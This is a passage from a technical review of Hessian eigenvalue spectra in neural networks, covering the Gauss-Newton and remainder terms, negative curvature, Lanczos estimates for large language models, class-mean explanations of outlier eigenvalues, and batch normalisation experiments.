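The paper does not explain how it scales the L1 and L2 figures. They cannot both be plain averages over the spectrum, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, and 0.025 is well below 0.434² (about 0.19). The ratio between the negative and positive sides is more reliable, because a common scale factor cancels out. Smoothing may also push the L1 ratio towards one, since it spreads every eigenvalue near zero equally over both sides. It affects the L2 energies much less, so 41 per cent against 12 per cent is the better comparison.

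Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that the earlier finding was an artefact of very small datasets. A network can classify every training image correctly on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet even a much larger one keeps making errors. The formula for R supports this explanation, because R and the negative curvature that comes with it persist as long as the errors do.

A small experiment is consistent with this explanation. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) predicts that negative eigenvalues should on average be proportional to the training loss. It tested this on a network with one hidden layer and 6,220 weights, trained on 500 MNIST digits, again with smoothed labels so that a true minimum existed. The sum of the negative eigenvalues rose linearly with the training loss. This network is much smaller than ResNet-18, and the two runs in the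 table differ in more than their data, so the explanation is plausible but has not been tested directly on ImageNet. A direct test could use the same network and schedule for every run and vary only the number of images.

Alain and colleagues searched along each Hessian eigenvector they had computed for the step that lowered the loss most. The largest reductions were in directions of negative curvature, and they remained available throughout training, while the reductions along positive directions shrank. Where the curvature λ was positive, the best step was close to 1/λ, as it would be on a quadratic. Where λ was negative, the best step had no clear relation to it, and the quadratic approximation was accurate only for very short steps.

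The directions of positive curvature still offered a larger total reduction in loss, because there were far more of them. The calculation also covered only the eigenvalues of largest magnitude, fewer than one in 10,000. Still, it suggests that an ordinary optimiser leaves unused some directions that would reduce the loss, even on a task as easy as MNIST. Those directions do not last, so a method that tried to exploit them would have to find them repeatedly.

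### How the two sources of curvature change

Papyan measured G and R separately, so he could investigate which of them produces each part of the spectrum. He trained VGG11 and ResNet18 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at 20 training-set sizes from 10 to 5,000 images per class. For each combination of network, dataset and size, he tried 100 initial learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.25, for a total of 16,000 runs, and kept the rate that gave the lowest final test error. Training lasted 200 epochs (passes over the data) on the two MNIST datasets and 350 on the two CIFAR datasets. He used momentum and mini-batches of 128, replaced the dropout layers in VGG11 with batch normalisation, and did not randomly alter the images.

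For a VGG11 trained on 5,000 MNIST digits per class, the outliers of H reappear in G at almost the same positions, and R has no outliers. The bulk of G is much narrower than that of H, while the bulk of R closely matches it, including its upper tail. On test images, the bulk of G is wider and accounts for the upper tail, so the bulk of H can be attributed to R only for the training loss.

Papyan examined the spectrum of R on test images and found it almost perfectly symmetric about zero, so each positive eigenvalue has a negative counterpart of about the same size. Away from zero, the density falls roughly as |λ|^−2.7, so eigenvalues twice as large are about six and a half times rarer. Papyan concludes that standard random-matrix models, which give a bulk with a sharp edge, cannot describe this spectrum.

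Sagun and colleagues reasoned that R must be small unless its spectrum is lopsided, because the Hessian's negative eigenvalues are small and come only from R. The symmetry Papyan found suggests the spectrum is not lopsided, and R is indeed small compared with the outliers. But there are only a handful of outliers, and R contributes most of the curvature in almost all the other eigenvalues. Dropping R is therefore reasonable when studying only the largest eigenvalues, but not when studying the bulk.

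It would also explain the ImageNet energies. If R dominates, the negative and positive sides should have nearly equal L1 energies, as they do. Positive outliers from G would tilt the L2 energies towards the positive side, since squaring gives large eigenvalues more weight. Nobody appears to have measured G and R separately for that ResNet-18, so this is an inference from a different network.

Papyan tracked G and R while training VGG11 on CIFAR-10. At each training-set size, G grows to a peak and then shrinks until it is negligible compared with R. The training error falls quickly in the first few epochs and slowly after that, and G peaks when the fast fall ends.

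The early growth of G may explain why the large negative eigenvalues disappeared in Ghorbani and colleagues' ResNet-32 measurements. G has no negative eigenvalues, so its growth would shift the spectrum in the positive direction, and this growth occurs at about the time those eigenvalues disappeared. However, the two studies used different networks, and measuring G and R at every tenth step of the first epoch would be a better test.

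The later decline is harder to interpret because Papyan divided all the eigenvalues by the edge of R's bulk before plotting, so the plots show the size of G relative to R. The decline could come partly from growth in R. G should shrink anyway, because the loss curves less as predictions become more confident, but the plots do not show how much of the decline comes from G shrinking and how much from R growing.

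The learning-rate schedule is a bigger problem. Papyan divided the rate by ten after one third of the epochs and again after two thirds, or at about epochs 117 and 233 on CIFAR-10. The peak comes too early for either cut to have caused it, but the long decline spans both. A cut usually lowers the training loss quickly, which makes predictions more confident, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that large eigenvalues shrink after a cut. The decline of G may therefore be partly due to the cuts rather than to longer training. Repeating the run at a constant learning rate would separate the two effects.

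Comparisons between training-set sizes have a similar weakness. With 10 images per class, the CIFAR-10 training set has only 100 images, which fit in one mini-batch, so 350 epochs take 350 steps. With 5,000 images per class, the same number of epochs takes almost 137,000 steps. A difference between the two could come from the amount of data or from the number of steps.

Papyan's finding that G becomes negligible on CIFAR-10 seems to conflict with the energies in the table. If only R remained, the final spectrum would be nearly symmetric, but Ghorbani and colleagues found about seven times as much L2 energy on the positive side as on the negative. Label smoothing may explain the difference. It keeps the best possible predictions short of certainty, so G does not vanish, while the errors that R depends on can still go to zero. Papyan lists no label smoothing in his setup. His final spectra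 for several datasets also show clear outliers, so G cannot have shrunk to the same extent in all his runs.

### A language model measured three times

Most of the work on language models starts from a finished model, but Meterez, Nair and colleagues (*A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, 2026) measured one during training. Their model has 150 million weights, excluding those that convert between words and vectors, and they trained it on 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They used Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, with batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences. They estimated the spectra of H and G after 10, 50 and 100 per cent of training.

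These measurements reach deeper into the spectrum, to smaller eigenvalues, than others do. As a rule of thumb, m Lanczos steps can resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, so the 1,200 steps used for each measurement can resolve eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest. Storing the vectors for one checkpoint took about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 GPUs. One random probe was enough because its noise averages out deep in the spectrum.

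Neither H nor G changed significantly between the halfway point and the end. For the two smaller batch sizes, the spectrum split into a head of roughly 8,000 eigenvalues and a long tail. Next-token prediction is a classification task with one class per vocabulary token, and this model's vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, so the head resembles the outliers of image classifiers on a larger scale. In the tail of G, the i-th largest eigenvalue was roughly proportional to 1/i. Most of the eigenvalues are small, but they decline gradually rather than collapsing to zero.

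H still had negative eigenvalues at the end of training. The researchers also rescaled H to account for Adam's division, since the rescaled matrix determines the stability of Adam's steps, and this made the negative eigenvalues especially large in magnitude. With batches of 1,024, the most negative rescaled eigenvalues were much larger in magnitude than the most positive ones, and their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in one type of layer. The researchers suspect that the cause is neurons that rarely activate. The gradients for these neurons are nearly always zero, so Adam divides by a number close to zero and magnifies any curvature. If that is right, these extreme values come more from Adam's scaling than from the shape of the loss.

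Meterez and colleagues found that the spectrum barely changed, but they plotted eigenvalues over six orders of magnitude, where a doubling looks small. They also report some late growth in curvature as the learning rate decayed. Even when the spectrum stays the same, the Hessian can change. Meterez and colleagues froze G at various checkpoints and tested how long a quadratic model built from it could predict the loss to within 10 per cent of the improvement. With batches of 64, the model built at the 90 per cent checkpoint stayed that accurate for 8.4 per cent of the whole training run. The one built at the halfway point failed almost at once, even though the spectrum was already close to its final form. This could be because the eigenvectors were turning, as LeNet's did, or because the steps were larger earlier in the run.

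The three checkpoints also miss the start of training. The earliest comes a tenth of the way through the run, which is about 4,600 steps with batches of 64 sequences. If language models lose their large negative eigenvalues within a few hundred steps, as ResNet-32 does, those eigenvalues were gone long before the first measurement.

### Released models with tens of billions of weights

Only single snapshots of the spectrum exist for the largest models. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) estimated the spectrum of a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights, built on Meta's Llama architecture, using a single random probe and ten Lanczos steps without reorthogonalisation. Each Hessian-vector product took about three hours on eight GPUs.

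Ten steps produce ten nodes. On text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the nodes ranged from about −82,000 to +21,000, and six were negative. One node, at 0.0145, had nearly all the weight. The other nine together had a weight of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The average weight of each of the 70 billion eigenvalues is 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, so this would correspond to about 50 eigenvalues far from zero. The true number could be quite different, because one probe gives a very noisy weight for each eigenvalue.

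The node near zero represents a wide range of eigenvalues. By the 1/m² rule, ten steps can resolve eigenvalues down to about a hundredth of the largest, or roughly 800. But Lanczos has to find both the negative and positive extremes, so its effective depth is only about five steps, which puts the limit nearer 3,300. This is consistent with the nodes on either side of the central one, which are at −7,015 and +4,249. An eigenvalue of 500, which would be enormous in the image networks described above, would be merged into the node at 0.0145. The Lanczos estimate therefore shows that the spectrum has extreme values and roughly how far they reach, but not the shape of the bulk or whether a gap separates it from the outliers.

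It is also unclear whether 0.0145 differs from zero. Rounding errors in single precision are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the largest number involved, or 0.005 for a matrix with an eigenvalue of −82,000. On news articles, the central node was at about one millionth. Granziol leaves open whether the Hessian has low rank or only has very many nearly flat directions.

Some of the outer nodes are probably duplicates. On the news articles, there is a node at −72,160 and another at −71,472, whose weight is less than a ten-thousandth of the average for a single eigenvalue. This is consistent with a ghost eigenvalue from a run without reorthogonalisation. Granziol compared runs with and without reorthogonalisation on a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters and found several ghosts within 25 steps, although the range of the spectrum and the shape of its bulk were preserved. He therefore advises using fewer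 than 20 steps when storing all the vectors is impractical.

The large negative eigenvalues are the most surprising result, and Granziol calls them strange. They would mean that the loss still curves steeply downwards in some directions after training. But he computed the loss on text chosen for the measurement, not on the model's training data, and a model at a minimum of its training loss need not be at a minimum of the loss on other text.

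His results for Pythia-12B, whose training data is public, suggest that this matters. When he measured the spectrum on the Pile, the model's training set, the negative eigenvalues disappeared as he increased the sample size. On text from outside the training set, a larger sample made all the eigenvalues smaller, but large negative ones remained. Small samples exaggerate both ends of the spectrum, and unfamiliar text leaves larger errors, which increase R. Both effects may have contributed to the −82,000 figure.

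Granziol and Juarev then used ten steps on OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights, and again found extremely large negative eigenvalues. They too measured on WikiText, in sequences of only 64 tokens, and did not reorthogonalise. They take the negative curvature as a sign that the model has not memorised this text. They describe the plot as only indicative, because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data and Granziol and Juarev lacked the computing resources to repeat the measurement with different sample sizes.

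A more thorough measurement of a much smaller model suggests that negative curvature is not just a product of short Lanczos runs. In *WinQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 200 probes and 100 Lanczos steps on a released LLaMA-3 model with about a billion weights. The main layers had a balanced mix of negative and positive eigenvalues, but the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, had no negative ones. However, they used only 200,000 tokens and also could not use the model's original training data.

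None of these estimates shows how the spectrum changed during training. The negative outliers of the 70-billion-weight model may have been there from the start, appeared late, or come from the later training that turned a Llama model into a DeepSeek one. Finding out would require intermediate checkpoints and a sample of the original data. So far, only simpler quantities have been tracked during the training of large models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* follows critical sharpness, its stand-in for the largest eigenvalue, through the training of OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion weights.

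## Why a few eigenvalues stand apart from the rest

In measurements on VGG11, Papyan traced the outliers to the Gauss-Newton term G and most of the bulk to the remainder term R. This doesn't explain why G has a few very large eigenvalues, or why there are about as many of them as classes. The loss function explains part of this, and the way gradients group by class explains more. Several papers from 2026 instead attribute the outliers to the depth of the network, the shape of the data, symmetry, or the behaviour of large random matrices.

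### What the loss function contributes

Most classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the outputs f₁, …, f_K for K classes into probabilities pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class t:

ℓ = −f_t + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Its first derivative with respect to output k is pₖ − 1 for the true class and pₖ for every other class. These are the errors that multiply the second derivatives of the outputs in R. A second differentiation removes the label altogether. The derivative of pₖ with respect to fⱼ is pₖ(1 − pₖ) when j = k and −pₖpⱼ otherwise, so the matrix A in the formula for G is diag(p) − ppᵀ, and

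G = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ (diag(pᵢ) − pᵢpᵢᵀ) Jᵢ

With two classes, this simplifies to

G = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ

where pᵢ is now the probability of the true class and dᵢ is the difference between the gradients of the two outputs. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. If every example moved from 0.5 to 0.99 while the output derivatives stayed fixed, all the eigenvalues of G, including the outliers, would shrink about 25-fold.

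Examples that the network is unsure about therefore dominate G late in training. One example at p = 0.5 has as much weight as 25 examples at p = 0.99. An example that the network gets confidently wrong, with p = 0.01, has a weight of 0.0099 in G, but its error in R is 0.99. Label smoothing limits how far G shrinks. With the setting Ghorbani and colleagues used, the loss is lowest when the true class has probability 0.91, so p(1 − p) levels off at about 0.08.

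In Papyan's CIFAR-10 run, G became negligible relative to R, which higher confidence alone cannot explain. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the error 1 − p falls 50-fold, so R should shrink faster than G if the derivatives of the outputs stay fixed. The derivatives must therefore have changed as well.

The formula also doesn't explain the number of outliers. Adding the same amount to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged, so each example contributes at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues to G. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 images could therefore contribute up to 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues, almost as many as the 460,000 weights of ResNet-32. The contributions of different images must point in similar directions for only about ten eigenvalues to be large.

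### Gradients that cluster by class

Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, looked for this shared structure. The method starts by rewriting the softmax factor as a sum over candidate classes c′:

diag(p) − ppᵀ = Σ_c′ p_c′ (p − e_c′)(p − e_c′)ᵀ

where e_c′ has a 1 in position c′ and zeros elsewhere. Inserting this into G gives

G = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c′ pᵢ,c′ gᵢ,c′ gᵢ,c′ᵀ, with gᵢ,c′ = Jᵢᵀ(pᵢ − e_c′)

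The vector gᵢ,c′ is the loss gradient that example i would have if its label were c′. A CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat has ten such vectors. The one for "cat" is its real gradient, and the other nine are the gradients it would have if it were labelled a dog, a ship and so on.

G is a second-moment matrix, not a covariance matrix, because it averages the products ggᵀ without first subtracting the mean of the vectors. For example, if vectors in the plane have mean (10, 0) and variance 1 in each direction, their covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 1, while their second-moment matrix has eigenvalues 101 and 1. The mean adds 100 to the first eigenvalue. If the vectors form K tight clusters with means far from zero, G has up to K large eigenvalues.

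Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, sorts the vectors by true class c and candidate class c′, which makes 100 groups for ten classes. The averages are weighted by probability, so a wrong label that the network finds plausible counts for more. The procedure splits G in stages:

1. Average the vectors within each group. Their spread around the group averages, or cross-class means, forms the matrix G_within.
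2. For each true class, average the nine cross-class means with a wrong candidate label. This gives ten class means. The spread of the cross-class means around them forms G_cross, with up to K² − 2K nonzero eigenvalues, or 80 for ten classes.
3. The ten class means themselves form G_class, which has up to ten nonzero eigenvalues. The average of all the class means accounts for the largest, and the differences between classes for the other K − 1.
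4. The ten groups with c = c′ contain the real gradients. Their means are close to zero once training has converged, so they contribute almost nothing.

The four matrices add up to G exactly, whether or not the gradients cluster. Measurements are therefore needed to determine whether the class means produce the outliers.

In the 2019 study, Papyan used the class means to predict where the outliers of G should lie. The calculation needs only averages and the eigenvalues of a K × K matrix, so it takes far less computation than extracting the outliers from the full network. He tested it on VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet40 with three small image datasets. The predictions fell slightly below the true values, and could not exceed them because the omitted parts of G have no negative eigenvalues. Papyan concluded that the class means explain the outliers and that averaging can replace extracting them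 from the full network. The class means also reveal how the few steep directions relate to the data, which cannot be learned from the eigenvalues alone.

### Removing one part at a time

The 2020 paper attributes each part of the spectrum by subtraction, which Papyan calls a knockout. He subtracts one of the four matrices from G, recomputes the spectrum and looks for what has disappeared. The network was VGG11, trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class. On a logarithmic scale, its G had three separate groups of eigenvalues:

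| Matrix subtracted from G | Effect on the spectrum |
|---|---|
| G_class | The K largest eigenvalues disappear |
| G_cross | A small group of roughly K² eigenvalues disappears |
| G_within | The main bulk disappears |
| Real gradients (c = c′) | No clear effect |

Removing G_within from G leaves a matrix with at most K² nonzero eigenvalues, so the bulk would have disappeared whatever the data looked like. The first row is better evidence, because subtracting some other matrix with ten nonzero eigenvalues would usually have left the outliers in place.

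The second row fits less well with Papyan's general scheme, in which the cross-class means produce a second group of outliers between the K largest eigenvalues and the main bulk. In this network, that group lay on the other side of the bulk, among smaller eigenvalues. The group and the bulk moved apart as training went on, but they merged when there were more training images. A count of outliers will therefore often miss the cross-class group.

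The within-cluster spread explains the bulk of G, but most of the bulk of H comes from R, which this hierarchy does not cover. Class means therefore explain the outliers but little of the other 99.99 per cent of the spectrum.

The gradients cluster because the network has learned activations that separate the classes. In a fully connected layer, an example's gradient is the product of the activations entering the layer and the error signal coming back from the output. Papyan found that a class's mean gradient is approximately the product of its mean activations and mean error signal. In a network of eight layers with 2,048 units each, the class means of the activations separated from the bulk with increasing depth, while the error signals lost class information as they propagated back towards the input.

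Papyan plotted the cross-class means for ten ImageNet classes at several points in training. They clustered by candidate class at first, and only later by true class. The change came around epoch 10 of 350 for VGG16 and epoch 18 of 350 for ResNet50. A likely reason is that an untrained network responds in much the same way to every image, so the gradient for an image depends mainly on the candidate class assigned to that image.

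Clustering by candidate class should give K − 1 large eigenvalues, one fewer than clustering by true class, because each example's candidate gradients, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero. So the number of outliers could stay almost constant while their eigenvectors change completely. This is a guess, because Papyan's plots show clusters and not eigenvectors.

### Depth and data

In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue that depth can split the spectrum even when the data is perfectly balanced. They study deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of weight matrices with no activation function in between, under the squared loss. The inputs are whitened, so they vary equally in all directions. The target is a linear map that uses r input directions and r output directions, all with equal strength. The starting weights are balanced across layers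 and aligned with the target.

Under these conditions, the nonzero eigenvalues form two groups once training has progressed far enough. The upper group has r² eigenvalues, each about D times as large as those in the lower group, where D is the number of layers. All D layers can produce a change to the overall map that connects an input direction and an output direction that are both in use, and their contributions to the curvature add up. If only one of the two directions is in use, only the first or the last layer can produce the change. In a simulation with three layers, ten inputs, 16 outputs and r = 4, the upper group had 16 eigenvalues, the lower group had 72, and the ratio was about three. The ratio still followed the depth in networks with tanh activations and two to seven layers.

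The title claims more than the theorem proves. The lower group has (d_in + d_out − 2r)r eigenvalues, where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. If the target uses every input and output direction, this number is zero and the split disappears. The split therefore depends on the task, because it needs a target that ignores some directions. Deng and colleagues claim only that imbalanced data is sufficient but not necessary for a split.

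The result also matches measured spectra poorly. A ten-class problem with r = 10 would have 100 eigenvalues in the upper group, not ten. A depth of 32 would separate the groups by a factor of 32, but the language-model spectra that Meterez and colleagues plotted spanned six orders of magnitude.

Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, study linear networks with squared loss too, but emphasise the data. They replace H by G, which becomes accurate as the loss falls. For whitened inputs with variance v in each direction, and layers that share the same singular values s₁, s₂, … (the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions), the nonzero eigenvalues are

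λᵢⱼ = v Σ_ℓ sᵢ^{2(D−ℓ)} sⱼ^{2(ℓ−1)}

with ℓ running over the D layers. If sᵢ and sⱼ both equal s, all D terms are the same and the sum is vDs^{2(D−1)}. If sⱼ is zero, only one term survives and the eigenvalue is vs^{2(D−1)}. The ratio between the two is D, which is Deng and colleagues' result. The two explanations do not conflict, at least in linear networks. The task determines which singular values are large, and depth determines how many terms add up.

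For a classifier that fits every label exactly, the formula for the sharpness becomes

λ₁ = D v^{1/D} a^{1−1/D}

where a is the share of training examples in the largest class. With four layers and v = 1, ten equally common classes give a sharpness of 0.71. If one class makes up half the data, the sharpness rises to 2.38. Going from four layers to eight with equally common classes raises it from 0.71 to 1.07, so the class shares can matter more than the depth.

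Singh and colleagues then dropped their assumptions one at a time, using subsets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. With standard random starting weights, sharpness still rose with the share of the largest class, and tanh activations gave qualitatively similar results. The theory failed with raw inputs, where sharpness no longer consistently followed the class share.

Raw inputs also weaken the effect of depth. For general inputs, the theory gives only a range for the sharpness, with an upper end D times the lower end. In a two-layer test, the sharpness was near the upper end for whitened data and near the lower end, which lacks the factor D, for the original data. Real images vary far more in some directions than in others, so the depth effect may be much smaller in practice than in the theorem. However, the two ends differ by only a factor of two in a two-layer network, so a deeper network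 would be a better test.

### Symmetry and its breaking

Arjevani argues that class-based explanations cannot be general, because outliers also appear in regression, which has no classes. In one of his examples, a three-layer network with a single output learns a simple function of d random inputs, and the number of outliers grows in proportion to d. He also objects to random-matrix models, which usually assume very large networks, because the same pattern appears in very small ones.

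Arjevani's own explanation starts from symmetry. Suppose a K × K matrix stays the same however the K classes are reordered. Its diagonal entries then all equal some number a, and its other entries all equal some number b. One eigenvalue is a + (K − 1)b, and the other K − 1 all equal a − b. If the classes become slightly different from one another, the repeated eigenvalue splits into K − 1 separate ones that stay close together. He argues that the clusters and outliers of a real Hessian arise in the same way, from repeated eigenvalues in a nearby, more symmetric problem.

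For data made of K Gaussian clusters with random centres, the symmetric problem replaces those centres with ones at right angles to one another. Moving the centres back to their original positions splits an eigenvalue of multiplicity K − 1 into K − 1 outliers, which would explain why the number of outliers grows with the number of classes. At the minima analysed for the symmetric problem, only 2K − 1 eigenvalues stay well away from zero as K grows.

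For two clusters, he makes the problem symmetric by removing the biases (added constants) from the network's last layer. All the nonzero eigenvalues then come in pairs. Restoring the biases splits the top pair into the two outliers that Sagun, Bottou and LeCun found in 2016.

These symmetries combine symmetries of the network's derivatives with symmetries of the data distribution, and differ from familiar ones such as swapping two hidden units. They can exist even when the weights have no symmetry. The detailed analysis covers three-layer ReLU networks. Arjevani gives only short sketches for most deeper architectures, and for a network trained on MNIST the symmetry is approximate and becomes clear only after he changes how he measures distances between weights. It is still unclear whether a ResNet or a large language model is close enough to a symmetric problem for the symmetry to explain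 its outliers.

His analysis also points to a gap between the measured Hessian of a ReLU network and the curvature of its expected loss, which is the loss averaged over an infinite amount of data. A ReLU has no second derivative at its kink at zero, and automatic differentiation treats it as zero there, but the kinks add curvature to the expected loss. For example, if x is a standard Gaussian variable and w is the weight, automatic differentiation gives ReLU(x − w) a second derivative of zero for every x, but the second derivative of its average over x is about 0.4 at w = 0. The missing curvature belongs to R, so measured values of G are unaffected, but standard measurements of R may give a wrong estimate of its part in the curvature of the expected loss, however many examples they use.

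### An outlier that appears during training

In random-matrix theory, a weak signal added to a large random matrix does not visibly change the spectrum. Once the signal exceeds a certain strength, one eigenvalue separates from the bulk, and its eigenvector points partly towards the signal. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) uses this idea to follow the Hessian along the path of gradient descent.

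One analysis covers a two-layer network in which only the first layer is trained. The inputs are Gaussian vectors with d entries, and the labels depend on only a few hidden directions. The number of examples N and the dimension d grow without limit while their ratio N/d stays fixed. The network learns some hidden directions within a few steps. Others are hard to learn, for example when the label is the square of the input's component along a direction and so doesn't depend on that component's sign. After any fixed number of steps, the weights are still uncorrelated with these hard directions.

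When N/d is above a threshold, an eigenvalue separates from the bulk of the Hessian spectrum, and its eigenvector points partly along the hard direction. Below the threshold, no eigenvector gives any information about that direction. For the squared-component example and a network with a single neuron, the calculated threshold is about 6 examples per dimension, which matches simulations with d between 1,000 and 4,000. The best known method needs only about 0.5 examples per dimension.

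The new outlier is negative, so it cannot account for the large positive outliers that Papyan traced to class means. The loss curves downwards along its eigenvector, so the network can escape in that direction and continue learning. In wide networks the outlier comes almost entirely from R, the only possible source of negative eigenvalues.

Montanari and Wang proved that the outlier appears, but their claim that it drives the later learning rests on a heuristic argument and simulations. In one simulation, with 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its initial value. The neuron aligned with the hidden direction only later, closing the gap between the two losses.

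### Which accounts predict change over time

Montanari and Wang's model comes closest to predicting an event during training, since its threshold depends on the number of steps taken so far. Arjevani's theory covers random starting weights and trained minima, but does not predict when the outliers emerge between the two. At the start, it predicts that almost all of a wide network's eigenvalues lie in a bulk near zero. Papyan's hierarchy can be measured at any checkpoint, but it describes the clusters at that checkpoint and does not predict how they will move.

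The linear-network theories predict growth. In Deng and colleagues' model with equal starting strengths, every layer has the same singular value μ, which changes at each step according to

μ ← μ + ημ^{D−1}(1 − μ^D)

so it approaches 1. With three layers, as μ rises from 0.5 to 1, the upper eigenvalues of G rise from 0.19 to 3 and the lower ones from 0.06 to 1. Both groups grow 16-fold, but the ratio between them stays at three. Singh and colleagues link the trace to the size of the weights. In their two- and four-layer networks on CIFAR-10, the trace and the squared size of the weights followed closely matching paths during training.

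Neither linear theory includes the shrinkage that confident predictions cause later in training. With the squared loss, the matrix A is the identity however well the network fits the data. In a cross-entropy classifier, the output derivatives can grow early in training, while p(1 − p) falls later. A 16-fold rise followed by a 25-fold fall would produce an early peak in G, like the one Papyan measured on CIFAR-10. Recording the output derivatives and the softmax factors separately during a single run would show whether this causes the peak.

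## Experiments that add or remove batch normalisation

The theories of outliers mostly leave out batch normalisation, although most of the image classifiers in these measurements use it. Several groups have trained the same network with and without it and compared the Hessians. They were testing the claim by Santurkar and colleagues that batch normalisation smooths the loss and so allows higher learning rates.

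### What a bound on one layer can show

Their theorems cover a single fully connected layer. For one unit of that layer, let y be the list of its outputs on the m examples of a mini-batch, σ their standard deviation and ŷ the normalised outputs. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Inserting a batch normalisation layer, with the same weights and a fixed γ, gives a new gradient ĝ with

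‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) [‖g‖² − (1/m)(Σᵢ gᵢ)² − (1/m)(g · ŷ)²]

The two terms are subtracted because adding the same amount to all m outputs, or stretching them away from their mean, changes nothing after normalisation, so ĝ has no component in either direction. The factor γ²/σ² lowers the bound further when σ is larger than γ, which the researchers found to be usual, and raises it when σ is smaller. A second theorem gives a similar reduction for the curvature along the gradient, and a third extends the gradient bound to the weights, for the worst-case input of a given size.

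They also measured how much the gradient of a VGG network on CIFAR-10 changed as they moved along it. Early in training, the change was nearly a hundred times larger without batch normalisation than with it.

Ghorbani et al. and Yao et al. both object that the theorems ignore how layers interact. Each layer's weights correspond to one diagonal block of the Hessian, and the entries outside these blocks measure how changing one layer alters the gradient in another. If two layers have one weight each, with diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c. At c = 10 they are 11 and −9, although each layer on its own has a curvature of 1.

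The Gauss-Newton term G has no negative eigenvalues, so its largest eigenvalue is at least that of any one block and at most the sum of the blocks' largest eigenvalues. This range is wide in a deep network. If 32 layers had equal curvatures that did not interact at first, and batch normalisation halved each curvature but made them add up completely, the largest eigenvalue of G would rise 16-fold. The theorems also assume that the weights stay fixed when the new layer is added, but two networks trained separately end up with different weights. Testing the claim therefore requires measuring the full Hessian during training.

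### Outliers in ResNets and VGG

Ghorbani and colleagues found that the outliers in the Hessian spectra of their VGG networks were extremely far from the bulk, while those of their ResNets were much closer to it. They suspected that batch normalisation explained the difference, so they added it to the networks that lacked it and removed it from those that had it.

They compared versions with and without batch normalisation of ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 after 48,000 steps, VGG on CIFAR-10 after 5,058 steps (about 13 passes over the data) and ResNet-18 on ImageNet at the end of training. In all three cases, the version without batch normalisation had outlier eigenvalues much further from the bulk. They saw the same at other points in training. The effect appeared both when they added the layers and when they removed them, so it is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one architecture.

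Ghorbani and colleagues also tracked the outlier ratio, λ₁/λ_K with K = 10, for ResNet-32. If there are K − 1 outliers, as earlier studies of small networks suggested, λ_K belongs to the bulk and the ratio is large. The ratio stayed significantly higher without batch normalisation throughout training. They concluded that batch normalisation pushes the outliers back towards the bulk, and proposed that this is why it speeds up training, since they believe outliers slow training down.

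The networks in each pair had taken the same number of steps, but their losses may have differed. The ratio only partly corrects for this. If every example became less certain by the same factor, all the eigenvalues of G would grow in proportion and their ratios would stay the same. But the remainder term R, which supplies most of the bulk, depends on the errors differently.

The ratio can also miss outliers. A spectrum with ten eigenvalues at 100 and the rest near 0.01 has λ₁/λ₁₀ = 1, as if it had no outliers. If one of the ten is at 100 and the other nine are at 10, the ratio is 10. When there are K outliers rather than K − 1, the ratio compares the largest outlier with the smallest, so the plotted spectra are better evidence.

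### Doubling the weights without changing the network

Ghorbani and colleagues used a ratio because raw eigenvalues depend on the size of the weights. Let w be the weights feeding a batch normalisation layer, and ignore the small constant ε in its denominator. Multiplying w by a positive number c leaves the loss unchanged:

L(cw) = L(w)

Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w), and differentiating again gives c²H(cw) = H(w). Therefore

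∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c and H(cw) = H(w)/c²

Doubling the weights halves the gradient and divides the curvature by four, while the network computes exactly the same outputs.

A loss that depends only on the direction of two weights shows why the lower curvature does not make the problem easier. Take L = 1 − w₁/√(w₁² + w₂²), which is lowest when w₂ = 0 and w₁ is positive. At (r, 0), the curvature in the w₂ direction is 1/r², so it is 1 at r = 1 and ¼ at r = 2. Near that point, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w₂ by 1 − η/r². Gradient descent therefore stays stable at learning rates up to four times as high when r = 2, but at the same learning rate each step removes only a quarter as much of the error in direction.

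The weights also grow by themselves. Since L(cw) does not change with c, the gradient is always at right angles to w. A plain gradient step therefore lengthens w, by Pythagoras's theorem:

‖w − η∇L‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L‖²

The raw curvature of a batch-normalised network can fall during training just because the norm of its weights grows, unless weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights) counteracts that growth. A network without batch normalisation has no such built-in trend, so comparing raw eigenvalues between the two can mislead in either direction.

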